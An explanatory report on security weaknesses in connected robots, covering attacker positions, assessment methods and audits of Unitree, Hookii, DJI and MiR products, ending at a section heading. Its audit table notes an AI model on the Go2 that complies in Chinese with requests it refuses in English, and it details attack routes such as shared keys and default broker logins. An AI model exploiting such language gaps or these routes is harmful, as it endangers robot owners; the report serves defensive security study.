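# Vulnerability classes in robots and embodied AI systems, and what they mean for security

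## The parts of a connected robot and where attackers can reach them

An embodied AI system is a machine in which AI software senses the physical world and acts on it through motors or other actuators. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, self-steering lawnmowers, four-legged inspection robots and humanoids. Most of those on sale are also networked computers that run an ordinary operating system, accept commands from a phone app and stay connected to their manufacturer's servers. Robot cybersecurity is the study of what an outsider can do through those links and how to prevent it.

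*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that researchers had classified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robotic systems by 2020. Real attacks are harder to find, and Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) knew of no major public attack on a humanoid when they wrote *SoK*, a review of 89 studies. For humanoids, at least, the evidence comes from people who took a robot apart and reported what they found.

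### The path of a command

Suppose an owner taps "forward" in a phone app. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications*, describe two routes the command can take. The app can send it through the manufacturer's cloud service, which works from anywhere, or straight to the robot over a local link, which is faster and needs no internet. Either way the app stores the credentials and composes the command, so a good deal of the system's trust starts on the owner's phone. (A part trusts an input, in the security sense, when it acts on that input without asking for further proof.)

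Before any of this can work, the robot needs Wi-Fi details and an owner. This set-up, called provisioning, often runs over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio link built into phones. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the process on the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. The app connects over BLE and sends an encrypted greeting. The robot replies with its software version and then, on request, its serial number. The app sends the Wi-Fi name, the password and a country code, and the robot joins the network and reports success. The app then sends the serial number and the user's account token to Unitree's cloud, which registers that account as the owner if no other account is already registered. Engineers call this trust on first use, because the robot accepts any device that completes the greeting as its owner's phone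 and the cloud accepts the first account to claim the robot as the buyer's.

Many robots that connect through the cloud use MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. A central server, the broker, passes messages between clients that never contact each other directly. Clients publish each message under a topic, a label such as "commands for this robot" or "battery level of that one", and the broker delivers it to the clients subscribed to that topic. As the drone news site DroneXL (2026) explains, security then depends on the broker enforcing which client may subscribe to which topic. A robot that does no checking of its own will act on whatever the broker delivers. Robots also send data out. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) examined a robotic lawnmower, the Hookii Neomow, that sent its GPS position every 30 seconds and its operating data every 5.

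The Go2 receives live control commands over WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in web browsers. A server helps the phone and robot connect, after which the robot sends video and status data to the phone and the phone sends back motion commands. Some simpler machines have no internet connection of their own. The HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot from the same study as the lawnmower, receives movement commands directly over BLE.

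The command has now reached the robot's main computer. In the Unitree G1, the humanoid that Mayoral-Vilches took apart, this is an eight-core processor running Linux. A master program starts and supervises the others, one of which receives commands from the network and passes them to the middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs. The most widely used open-source robot middleware is the Robot Operating System (ROS) and its successor ROS 2. Despite their names, neither is an operating system. Software built on ROS forms a graph of small programs called nodes, which send their results to each other as messages. One node reads the camera, another works out where the robot is, and another plans the next step.

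ROS 2 usually sends these messages over the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard under which programs on the same network discover each other automatically. This lets engineers add a sensor without rewriting the programs around it. But unless the manufacturer turns on the optional security functions of DDS, a node will exchange messages with any program that joins the network.

The G1's main motion program turns "forward" into movements of individual joints, using a second program's running estimate of the body's state. The commands then go to the motor controllers, small chips that set the current in each motor. Each controller runs its own firmware, the software stored in a device to operate its hardware. In the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested, the main board reaches two motor controllers over a CAN bus, a wiring standard from the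 car industry. A classic CAN message includes no proof of who sent it, so a controller without its own check will act on any well-formed message on the bus.

Any checking therefore happens mostly early on the path. The cloud checks the user's login, and the later parts rely on the earlier checks. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, makes the general point that authentication (checking who or what is making a request) at one layer does not automatically extend to the next. An attacker who can insert a message partway along the path does not have to defeat the earlier checks.

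Over-the-air updates, which are new firmware the manufacturer sends over a network or radio link, are a second path into the robot and can matter more than the first. On the G1, the update programs are among the first to start, and one of them keeps a lasting connection to an outside server. Since an update can replace the programs that do the checking, the robot needs a reliable way to tell a genuine package from a forged one, usually a digital signature that only the manufacturer can produce. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that Unitree protected its update packages with key material that an attacker could obtain, so a robot might accept altered firmware as genuine.

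### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit

A weakness is a type of error in design, code or settings that can, but does not always, lead to a vulnerability. The *weakness* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities "under certain circumstances". A vulnerability is a particular weakness in a particular product that an attacker can use. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, includes configuration and design decisions among the causes on its *Vulnerability* page, alongside software defects. This breadth is useful for robots because software that works exactly as its programmers intended can still let an attacker in. A vulnerability class is a group of vulnerabilities that share the same underlying error. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability.

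A flaw in an industrial arm shows how a weakness, a vulnerability, a vulnerability class and an exploit differ. According to *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), an advisory from the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots, the control software of its arms, PolyScope 5, includes a server that accepts commands over the network. The server passed input to the operating system without neutralising the special characters that an operating system reads as instructions. This type of error, usually called OS command injection, is the weakness. The vulnerability is its presence in PolyScope 5 before version 5.25.1, where it let anyone who could reach the server run commands on the arm's controller without logging in. Together with command-injection flaws in other companies' robots, it forms a vulnerability class. An exploit would be an input that makes PolyScope run an attacker's command. The advisory mentions no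 known public exploitation, but a flaw can be a vulnerability without having been exploited. An attacker could not use this one remotely on an arm whose owner has switched the server off.

Three public systems classify, identify and rate security flaws. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered list of weakness types, in which OS command injection is number 78. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known vulnerability in a specific product its own number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a formula for rating severity from 0 to 10. The PolyScope flaw scored 9.8 under version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4.0.

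### Where an attacker can stand

CVSS distinguishes four kinds of reach, according to the security company Sophos: network, adjacent, local and physical. These categories are too coarse for robots. The PolyScope flaw counts as "network", but the advisory says that company firewalls typically block direct access from the internet, so the likely attacker is already inside the factory's network. A stranger abroad and a paying customer would also count as "network", but a designer has to stop each of them in a different place. Six attacker positions cover the documented cases better.

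Attackers get the most access when they can physically touch the robot. Through the Go2's USB port, Huang and colleagues could copy the main computer's entire storage without a password, and they report that the same port lets an attacker write modified software back. Surve and colleagues point out that humanoids work in hospitals, factories and public venues, where anyone can walk up to them. Such an attack may seem less likely on a robot in a locked flat.

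An attacker within radio range needs neither physical contact with the robot nor the Wi-Fi password. The datasheet for the HOBOT's radio module gives a range of up to about 70 metres, though walls will shorten that. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed a flaw in the Unitree G1 that an attacker can exploit from within radio range. According to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*, the flaw gives the attacker root access, meaning full control of the operating system, on the computer that handles the robot's locomotion.

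An attacker on the local network might be a guest with the Wi-Fi password or malicious software on an office laptop. The open design of DDS matters most for attacks from this position. NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, lists a Go2 flaw in which the middleware accepted messages from any machine on the same network. That flaw also led to root access, although only after someone pressed a button on the robot's controller. Huang and colleagues found that the Go2 phone app ran a relay that let any other app on the same phone send commands to the robot.

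An attacker can rarely contact a home robot directly from the internet, because home routers normally block connections that no device inside has requested. But the robot opens its own connection to the manufacturer's server and receives commands through it, so attackers target that server. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that Hookii's broker, the server that relays commands to its lawnmowers, still used its default administrator login. They counted 267 connected lawnmowers through the broker and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. Most of these researchers work for Alias Robotics, a robot-security company with an interest in alarming results, and they assigned the severity scores themselves. The lawnmower count is harder to dispute because it came from the manufacturer's own broker.

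Ordinary customers are easy to overlook as a source of unauthorised access because they are allowed to log in. The engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller, so he extracted the token that proved he owned it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that DJI's servers accepted this token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) lists remote control and live camera and microphone access among the consequences. The servers correctly authenticated the token as a real customer's, but failed at authorisation, which means checking whether an identified party may do what it asks. DJI fixed the fault on its side with two patches in February 2026, which required no action from owners.

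The sixth position is in the supply chain, inside a part or service that the robot's manufacturer has approved. Li and colleagues analysed 507 robot apps and describe how old third-party software kits spread outdated cryptography across brands. The G1 that Mayoral-Vilches examined ran a version of ROS 2 whose support had ended in May 2023. The manufacturer also holds this position, as does anyone who breaks into its systems. Sabouri cites a tunnelling service that kept Unitree robots connected to company servers without their operators' knowledge, and calls it potential backdoor access.

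Physical access to one robot can also give an attacker remote access to others. A researcher opened a single Shark vacuum cleaner and extracted its certificate, the digital identity it uses to log in to the cloud. With that certificate, the researcher could communicate through the cloud with other Shark devices in the same region, according to Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*. In 24 hours the researcher observed more than 1.5 million devices there, of which about 673,000 responded in a way that suggested they would run remote commands, though this does not prove that each was exploitable. A physical access requirement is therefore little reassurance, because an attacker can buy the one unit that needs opening. The relevant target is the fleet, meaning all units of a model that share a vendor's cloud service, keys or software.

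### What is different about a robot

Much of this also applies to other connected devices, such as doorbell cameras. BLE set-up, MQTT brokers, Linux, phone apps and update servers are standard in these devices, and robots that use them have the same common flaws. Huang and colleagues found ten flaws in the Go2, only one of which concerned the AI model that lets the robot converse. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported 38 vulnerabilities across the lawnmower, the exoskeleton and the window cleaner, and considered the basic authentication failures that all three shared unsophisticated.

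Unlike a hacked doorbell, a hacked robot can move and run into someone. A 50 kg quadruped walking at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules of kinetic energy, which Sabouri compares to a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres.

A moving robot also has to map the place it works in, so its sensors record more than the single view a fixed camera covers. The Hookii lawnmower held 456 megabytes of 3D mapping data, including the boundaries of its owner's property, and more than 18 megabytes of camera images.

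Timing is the subtler difference. A legged robot corrects its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and Sabouri warns that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step on the stairs. But the same survey gives 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for ordinary handheld control, and robots like the G1 compute their balance on board, so a slow link is mainly a danger during difficult manoeuvres. Still, the need for speed limits what a defender can do. A defender can't safely cut the power to a suspect robot while it is walking, as they could with an office computer, because it would fall over. Encryption and checks on commands also take time, though often very little. Li and colleagues found robot apps that sent live video with no encryption at all. They connect this with the demand for low delay, though it is impossible to tell from the code alone why a developer left encryption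 out.

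## How assessments find weaknesses and sort them into classes

Security testers look for flaws along the path a command takes, from the phone app through the cloud to the motors. They usually buy the robot first, which gives them physical access and plenty of time. Then they take it apart, copy its software, record its messages, read its app's code, test its cloud service and try to confirm the flaws they suspect. Few teams do all of this for every robot.

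### The steps of an assessment

A teardown shows which computers a robot contains and which connectors lead to them. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) advises testers to open every unlocked door, then the locked ones, and to check whether the ventilation holes are wide enough to reach a port through. It also advises looking behind removable parts, because unplugging a sensor can expose an internal port that nobody thought to protect.

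Next, testers try to get a copy of the firmware by reading it from the robot's storage, intercepting an update or sometimes downloading it from the manufacturer. They can then study the programs without running them, a method called static analysis. Programs normally ship as machine code, so testers use tools that reconstruct something closer to what the programmer wrote. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this with the 9.2-megabyte master program of the Unitree G1 humanoid. Other weaknesses are easier to find. Mayoral-Vilches reports that, on the same robot, an AI agent found a private key (the secret half of a digital identity) in a file that any program could read.

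Traffic capture means recording what the robot, the app and the cloud send each other. Even an encrypted recording shows which servers the robot contacts and how often. Testers can also place their own computer between the app and the cloud and present a false certificate. An app that accepts it would also accept an attacker's. In a replay test, they record a genuine command and send it again later. If the robot carries out the repeated command, it is failing to detect and reject old messages.

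The phone app often reveals more than the robot does, and anyone can download it. Decompiling the app turns it back into roughly readable code. That code has to contain the format of the robot's commands, and it sometimes contains keys. Decompiling the Hypershell exoskeleton's app revealed a list of 177 commands.

Cloud testing examines whether the manufacturer's server checks permissions on every request. The Robot Security Framework has testers log in, record the requests they make, log out and send the same requests again. Testers then send them from an account with fewer rights. If the server still carries out the requests either time, the permission check is missing. This testing raises legal and ethical problems because the server belongs to someone else and holds strangers' data.

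In the last step, testers trigger the flaw on their own unit to confirm its effect, because code can contain an error that no outside input ever reaches. Careful testers do this without causing damage. The researchers who tested the HOBOT window cleaner, for example, sent harmless test data to its update service and did not replace its software. The framework also includes a test that applies only to machines that move, in which testers disable a proximity sensor and check that the robot refuses to drive.

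### IOActive's survey of 2017

IOActive, a security consultancy in Seattle, made an early attempt to compare robots from several manufacturers. Its paper *Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (Cerrudo and Apa, 2017) reported nearly 50 vulnerabilities in products from six companies. The sample included SoftBank's humanoids NAO and Pepper, industrial arms from Universal Robots, and Rethink Robotics' Baxter and Sawyer. The testing took six months, according to an IOActive press release.

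Cerrudo and Apa did not have all of the robots because some were too expensive or impossible to ship. They concentrated on apps, operating systems and firmware images, and thought this made no difference to the results. That is reasonable for a password left in an app, but less so for claims about what a machine would physically do. They also called the work "not even a deep, extensive security audit", so the true number of flaws was probably higher.

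They sorted what they found into seven categories:

- insecure communications, such as commands sent without encryption
- authentication issues, where a service asked for no password or an attacker could get around the check
- missing authorisation, which let people install software without permission
- weak cryptography
- privacy issues, such as apps that sent out a user's location without consent
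- weak default configuration, including default passwords that owners could not change
- vulnerable open-source frameworks and libraries, above all ROS

The paper gives no count for each category, and the categories overlap. Missing authorisation is an error, but loss of privacy is a consequence that several of the other errors can cause. ROS is listed for its unencrypted messages, authentication problems and weak authorisation, which all have their own categories. In their technical appendix, Cerrudo and Apa describe network services on Universal Robots' arms that fit two categories because they required no login and did not encrypt their traffic.

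### Sorting by layer and sorting by error

The Robot Security Framework, which Alias Robotics and the University of Twente published a year later, sorts flaws by which of four layers of the robot they are in. The physical layer covers ports and exposed parts, and the network layer covers the robot's internal and external links. The firmware layer includes the operating system and middleware, and the application layer covers accounts, permissions, privacy and control apps. The framework splits these layers into 14 smaller areas and lists checks for each area, giving a reason and a test method for every check.

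Mayoral Vilches and colleagues took much of this from Shyvakov's 2017 framework, but they disagreed with it about internal networks. Shyvakov assumed that normal users would not connect to a robot's internal network, and so gave it less attention. The newer framework requires the same security inside as outside. The case for this is stronger, since a motor controller that accepts every message on its bus is only as safe as the least secure part connected to that bus.

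A list of layers helps testers avoid missing part of the machine, but it is less useful for explaining what went wrong. The framework checks for encryption on the internal network, on the external network and in the application layer, so a manufacturer that encrypts nothing would receive three findings for what may be one bad decision.

Sorting by error, as CWE does, puts those three findings together. Flaws with the same cause often need the same remedy, whether they occur in an app, a robot or a server. But a single flaw can involve several errors, and someone has to decide which one is the root cause. It makes sense to search for flaws layer by layer, then group them by error in the report.

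### Ten flaws in one four-legged robot

An audit of the Unitree Go2 shows how much grouping weaknesses by layer can differ from grouping them by underlying error. In December 2025 Huang and colleagues, most of them at Shandong University in China, published tests of the robot's radio links, phone app, cloud service, AI model and USB port. They recorded Bluetooth traffic, decompiled the app, altered requests to the cloud and gave the AI model similar prompts in English and Chinese. They grouped their ten findings into three layers, and the right-hand column below sorts them by underlying error.

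| Layer | Finding | Underlying error |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and control | 1. Every robot and every copy of the app use the same encryption key | Hard-coded key |
| Sensors and control | 2. Every phone sends the robot an identical greeting | Authentication without fresh proof |
| Sensors and control | 3. Anyone with the shared key can read the owner's Wi-Fi password during set-up | Hard-coded key |
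| Sensors and control | 4. The app accepts any server certificate | Missing certificate check |
| Sensors and control | 5. The factory password for remote login keeps working | Default password |
| Core components | 6. The AI model complies in Chinese with requests it refuses in English | Inconsistent safety filter |
| Core components | 7. Any app on the owner's phone can send commands through a relay | Missing authentication |
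| Core components | 8. A stranger can register an unclaimed robot | Weak proof of ownership |
| Core components | 9. A stranger can cancel the owner's registration | Weak proof of ownership |
| External interfaces | 10. The USB port allows anyone to copy or replace the stored software | Missing authentication |

Sorting the findings by layer shows that the robot's wireless and network connections are its worst part, with half of the findings. Sorting them by error shows that missing or weak authentication occurs in all three layers. The shared key causes findings 1 and 3 and also helps an attacker with 2 and 8, so giving each robot its own key would do more good than a reader might expect from the list.

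The audit is useful partly because its authors are academics who were not promoting a security product. But the paper does not name the firmware version, so a Go2 owner cannot tell which flaws remain. Its overview describes the fifth flaw as outdated Wi-Fi encryption, while the detailed text describes a default password. Huang and colleagues call all ten flaws previously undocumented, which is doubtful for the Bluetooth ones. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* had already covered the UniPwn exploit in September 2025, and Sabouri describes it as a Bluetooth attack that could spread from robot to robot. The paper also presents the Go2's problems as typical of legged and humanoid robots, which a study of one model cannot show.

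### Three consumer robots and an AI tester

In March 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published their study of the Hookii lawnmower, the Hypershell exoskeleton and the HOBOT window cleaner. Lucas Apa, one of the eight authors, had also co-written IOActive's 2017 survey. CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source AI agent developed by Alias Robotics, did much of the testing.

The agent started with only each product's name. It searched for network and radio interfaces, tested them for weaknesses, and developed exploits where it could. The team then assessed what those exploits could achieve. A human operator guided the work and intervened for safety when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud. The paper often calls the discoveries autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) prefers "automated" in a later paper, *Certifying Ghosts*, because people still take part, and that word suits this study better.

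The lawnmower had nine of the 38 flaws, the exoskeleton had 12 and the window cleaner had 17. The testing took about 7 hours, or roughly 3 if three agents worked in parallel. The paper estimates that experts using traditional methods would have needed 33 hours.

That ratio is based on durations that, according to the paper, "do not represent controlled measurements". They are approximate, count only active analysis and leave out the validation of some flaws. The 33 hours are an estimate and fit badly with the abstract, which claims that the same discoveries would once have taken months. The one actual human assessment the paper mentions for comparison was by an outside team, which tested the exoskeleton in about 5 hours and got similar results.

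The people guiding the agent included robot-security specialists, so the study cannot show how far a beginner would get, despite its conclusion that anyone could now do this. Many of the agent's exploits worked, so it can clearly find real flaws, but how much expert time it saves is less clear. A controlled test would give the same robots to people of equal skill, some with the agent and some without, and have an outsider judge the findings.

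### Sorting the 38 findings

The study's appendix gives each finding a CWE number. The table below uses these numbers to sort the findings by type of error, with the number of findings for each type in brackets.

| Underlying error | CWE types | Lawnmower | Exoskeleton | Window cleaner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or faulty access checks | 306 (3), 862 (2), 639 (2), 284 (2), 307 (1) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
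| Hard-coded or default credentials | 798 (6), 1392 (1) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Poorly protected communication | 319 (3), 294 (1), 328 (1), 923 (1) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Exposed information and privacy failings | 200 (2), 359 (2) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| File permissions and debugging functions | 489 (1), 732 (1), 1191 (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Updates accepted without a signature check | 494 (2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
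| Outdated software | 1104 (2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unsafe input handling | 120 (1), 190 (1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 400 (1), 656 (1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 9 | 12 | 17 | 38 |

The first two rows account for 17 of the 38 findings, or 45%. They cover missing authentication (306), missing authorisation (862), permission checks that a user can evade by changing an identifier (639), poor access control in general (284), weak limits on login attempts (307), and hard-coded (798) or default (1392) credentials. These 17 include 14 of the 16 findings that the authors rated critical. The other two are the updates without a signature check.

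The figure of 17 depends on some debatable labels. The default login on the lawnmower's cloud broker is both a credential problem and a configuration fault. The manufacturer's database counts as poor access control, although the mistake was leaving it open to the internet without a firewall. Moving both to configuration would leave 15. But the window cleaner obeys replayed commands, a weakness officially classed as an authentication bypass (CWE-294). Its update service requires no login, and the entries on file permissions and on a chip's debugging port also concern access. Counting those four would raise the 17 to 21. Access and credentials therefore account for between 39% and 55% of the list.

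The label "hard-coded credential" looks wrong for the exoskeleton's pairing secret. According to the study, the server discloses the secret to any logged-in user, which is an authorisation failure.

The total of 38 also includes doubtful entries and a duplicate. Two entries concern data-protection law and have no severity score. Two more come from reading code and have no working exploit, one is a guess from a chip's default settings, and one describes a leak that the team saw once and could not reproduce. One entry lists the window cleaner's app as weak because its code isn't disguised, although Alias Robotics argues in its own framework against relying on that kind of secrecy. Two of the lawnmower's entries describe the same unencrypted link. Dropping the doubtful entries and counting that link once leaves 30 findings, of which 16, just over half, still concern access or credentials.

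### Have the classes stayed the same?

IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), a blog post about the study, calls the vulnerability classes "identical" to those of 2017. This is broadly right, since each of the seven 2017 categories matches at least one of the 38 findings. But categories as wide as "authentication issues" and "weak cryptography" would also fit most flaws in a router or a baby monitor, so the match is weak evidence that robot security in particular has not improved.

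The study's inventory doesn't fully support the post's claim that the three robots had none of the basic protections IOActive recommended in 2017, such as encryption and authentication. It lists no unencrypted communication for the exoskeleton and no unsigned firmware for the lawnmower, though a missing entry doesn't prove that a protection exists. The exoskeleton's cloud service also required a login for at least some requests.

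Some classes have changed. The 2017 list has nothing like the Go2's language-dependent safety filter. In 2017, Cerrudo and Apa demonstrated a buffer overflow, in which an oversized input overwrites neighbouring memory, in Universal Robots' arms, but the closest entry in the 2026 study is one of that study's two entries without a working exploit.

A bigger problem is that no manufacturer appears in both samples, so comparing them cannot show whether any company improved. The 2017 survey covered six companies and included industrial arms, while the 2026 study covered three consumer products from China and Taiwan. The command-injection flaw in Universal Robots' arms suggests that at least one of the original six companies still had trouble with exposed network services in 2026, but that is only one flaw, and the company fixed it.

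The choice of robots probably has a large effect on what an assessment finds. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call their three products representative without explaining how they picked them, and they concede that three robots cannot represent the whole market. Sabouri notes that Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot uses different cryptographic keys for each unit, whereas Unitree's robots have had credentials that worked across a fleet. That comparison relies on public documents, not on tests of Spot, but it is a reason to expect different results from a different sample.

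IOActive and Alias Robotics both sell robot security, and IOActive's post ends by inviting businesses to hire it. Alias Robotics sells a defensive product called the Robot Immune System. Its project of the same name partly funded the study, and the European Innovation Council lists an EU contribution of about €2.5 million to that project. Mayoral-Vilches has since used a robotic lawnmower and a humanoid to argue for the product. These commercial interests don't change whether an exploit works, but they are a reason to be careful with the choice of targets and with sweeping statements about the industry.

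Still, researchers with no such product have found much the same problems. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) reports that Denning and colleagues found vulnerabilities in three household robots in 2008. In 2012, McClean and colleagues set up a ROS system as a decoy at a hacker conference and reported unencrypted messages, unprotected network ports and unencrypted stored data. Together with the Shandong audit, these findings have been fairly consistent over 17 years.

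Researchers repeatedly find missing authentication, shared credentials and unprotected communication in the robots they choose to test. Nobody knows how common these flaws are among all robots on sale, because researchers publish the flaws they find but seldom the checks that a robot passed. To find out, someone would have to run the same checklist on a random sample of robots and publish both passes and failures.

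## Configuration faults

A configuration fault occurs when a product has a security protection available but ships or runs with it turned off. For example, a robot may be able to encrypt its messages but have encryption disabled in its settings. These faults are among the flaws that researchers keep finding, and they can be fixed without new software.

A rough test for a configuration fault is whether someone could correct it by changing a value without changing the program. A missing feature is different because there is nothing to switch on. For example, the standard version of ROS 1 cannot check who is sending a message. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* explains that its master node, the program that tells the other nodes where to find each other, trusts every program that connects. A coding error, such as the command-injection flaw in Universal Robots' arms, is a mistake in the program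 itself, and only a new version of the software removes it.

The Reachy Mini, a desktop robot from Pollen Robotics, converses using a large language model, and its owner can edit the model's instructions on a settings page. Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* that this page accepted changes from any device on the same network without a login. They used a second device to make the robot answer in Spanish. The web framework behind the page normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but the app's launch code overrode this restriction. Another service in the same app, which controls the robot's hardware, kept it.

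Akingbola and colleagues blame a "deployment gap", in which tools meant for developers reach consumers with their permissive defaults unchanged. That explanation doesn't quite fit their own case, because the framework's default was safe and a developer changed it. They also examined 11 hobby and student projects built with similar tools and found that 10 accepted changes without a login, which is evidence about developers' habits but not about robots on sale.

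### The main forms

Default passwords are the most familiar configuration fault. Campazas-Vega, Miguel-Diez and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Issues in Robotic Platforms*, tested the four-legged Unitree A1 and the humanoid Pepper. Both had default passwords found in widely available lists of common passwords, and neither robot limited the number of guesses. An owner can change a default password, unlike a hard-coded one, but has to know that it exists.

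Debug services let engineers inspect a robot during development, and manufacturers sometimes forget to turn them off before sale. JVN's *Multiple vulnerabilities in DEEBOT PRO M1, DEEBOT PRO K1VAC* (2026), an entry in a Japanese vulnerability database, covers two Ecovacs cleaning robots. Both still ran a telnet server, an old type of remote login, and a debugging web server from which an outsider could retrieve floor maps and logs. The Japanese distributor says it has notified all users and that all affected robots now have the update.

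File permissions determine which users and programs may read or change a file. On the Hookii lawnmower, any program could rewrite several system files, including the list of sources the mower gets new software from. This helps an attacker who already controls one minor program take over the rest of the system, but it does not give an outsider a way in.

Outdated components are a borderline case. A repaired version exists, but the robot runs the old one, and usually only the manufacturer can replace it. The two Ecovacs robots contained a cellular modem with a flaw that had received its CVE number in 2021. The evidence is weaker for the Hookii mower. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list old versions of two programs on it, but these versions come with Debian 11, the mower's operating system. Debian often repairs programs without changing their main version number, so the number alone does not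 prove the known flaws were still there.

The last main form is a service that anyone on the internet can reach, although only the manufacturer or the owner needs it. The Hookii mower's cloud had two such services.

### How one lawnmower led to 267

The AI agent that tested the Hookii mower started on the mower's local network, where it found an open debug service that gave root access to anyone who connected. With that access, the agent read a settings file containing a login for Hookii's MQTT broker. Every mower used the same login. The agent then used the broker's default administrator login to open a management interface listing the 267 mowers.

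The table lists these three faults, then two more that the agent found along the way.

| Fault | What it gave an attacker | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Debug service open on the local network | Root access to one mower | Switch the service off before sale |
| Same broker login stored on every mower | A valid login to the cloud | Give each mower its own login, limited to its own messages |
| Default administrator login on the broker | The list of mowers and the ability to command them | Change the password |
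| Manufacturer's database open to the internet | The names of 11 database users | Add a firewall rule |
| Encryption switched off | Readable GPS positions and other data in transit | Switch encryption on at both ends |

Four of the five repairs are settings. Separate logins take more work, because the factory has to create one for each mower and the broker has to enforce its limits. (Sharing one secret across a fleet is also a cryptographic problem.)

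An attacker who knew the broker's address and the default login could have skipped the mower, because the management interface was on the internet. Closing the debug service would have protected the mower and the login stored on it, but the fleet most urgently needed a new administrator password. Even a new password might not have been enough, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in their discussion that the shared mower login gives access to the whole fleet. However, their description of the test attributes the list and the commands to the administrator login, and they don't show how far the mower login alone would get an attacker.

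Disabled encryption is the clearest configuration fault of the five, because the mower's settings had an encryption entry set to "off". Turning encryption on would not have stopped the attack, however, because the agent logged in with valid credentials.

Someone else may have found the broker first. Its records showed that an outside client had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. The study doesn't identify the client, which could just as easily have been a business partner or a curious owner as an intruder.

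### The MiR defaults of 2020

Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), a Danish company, makes wheeled robots that carry goods through factories and hospitals. Alias Robotics reported a series of flaws in them, which were given vulnerability identifiers in 2020. Many of the flaws were default settings. *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says the robots could start up from a USB drive and had no password on their BIOS, the software that starts the computer. It describes both as insecure defaults that integrators, the companies that install robots for customers, could change. MiR had told integrators in writing to consider changing them.

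The operating system had similar problems. The robots ran Ubuntu 16.04, a version of Linux. NVD's *CVE-2020-10279* lists insecure home-directory settings and ways for users to gain more access than they were granted. MiR replies in *PSA-010* (2021) that only its own support staff had accounts on the operating system, and that this made the flaw hard to exploit. Yet MiR rates the flaw's severity at 9.8, higher than CISA's 8.4. MiR corrected the settings in version 2.8.3 of its software and replaced the operating system in version 3.

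MiR's default passwords were more dangerous. Robots shipped before June 2020 had them on both the Wi-Fi access point (MiR, *PSA-002*, 2021) and the safety controller (MiR, *PSA-007*, 2021). An attacker in Wi-Fi range could use the first to reach the robot's internal network and the second to disable the emergency stop. Since June 2020, MiR has given each robot unique passwords for both, printed on paper, but owners of older robots have to change theirs themselves. MiR's *PSA-003* still lists all versions as shipping with default passwords for the web interface, so the company has only partly fixed the problem.

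### Robots on the open internet

Researchers can count one kind of configuration fault, robots left exposed to the internet, from outside because these robots answer anyone who contacts them. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* describes searches of the whole IPv4 address space in 2017 and 2018 for ROS master nodes. The researchers found more than 100, including two of their own robots, which they had never meant to put online. Some of the others were simulations, but Brown University (2018) reported that up to 19 were fully operational robots. With the owner's consent, the researchers read the sensors of a robot at a US university and moved it.

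The newest comparable count appears to be from autumn 2023. For *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, Chen, Der and colleagues ran three scans about a month apart and found an average of 194 hosts, compared with 123 in the earlier scans. Cleaning robots, which the earlier team had not seen, accounted for 57 of the 194 hosts and most of the increase. Simulations accounted for 31 hosts, and 82 were probably physical systems that the team could not classify. Research institutions' share of the hosts fell from about 70% to 35%.

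The scans covered only ROS 1, so they missed robots running ROS 2, where security is optional. Of the 381 hosts found, 240 appeared in only one scan. Owners may have switched robots off between scans, or the robots' internet addresses may have changed. Chen and colleagues also set up decoy ROS systems and recorded programs searching for ROS, but saw no sign that any were malicious.

Alias Robotics' *Researchers publish a tool to hunt for hackable robots* reports a much larger figure, nearly 9,000 insecure industrial routers. The figure covers routers that might have robots behind them, so it can't be compared with the others.

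Chen and colleagues' scans for ROS found only a couple of hundred exposed hosts worldwide, which probably understates the problem. A home robot that connects only to its manufacturer's cloud will not show up in such a scan, however badly the manufacturer has configured that cloud. Through Hookii's broker alone, the AI agent could see more robots than Chen and colleagues found in any of their scans.

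### Is an open debug port a configuration fault?

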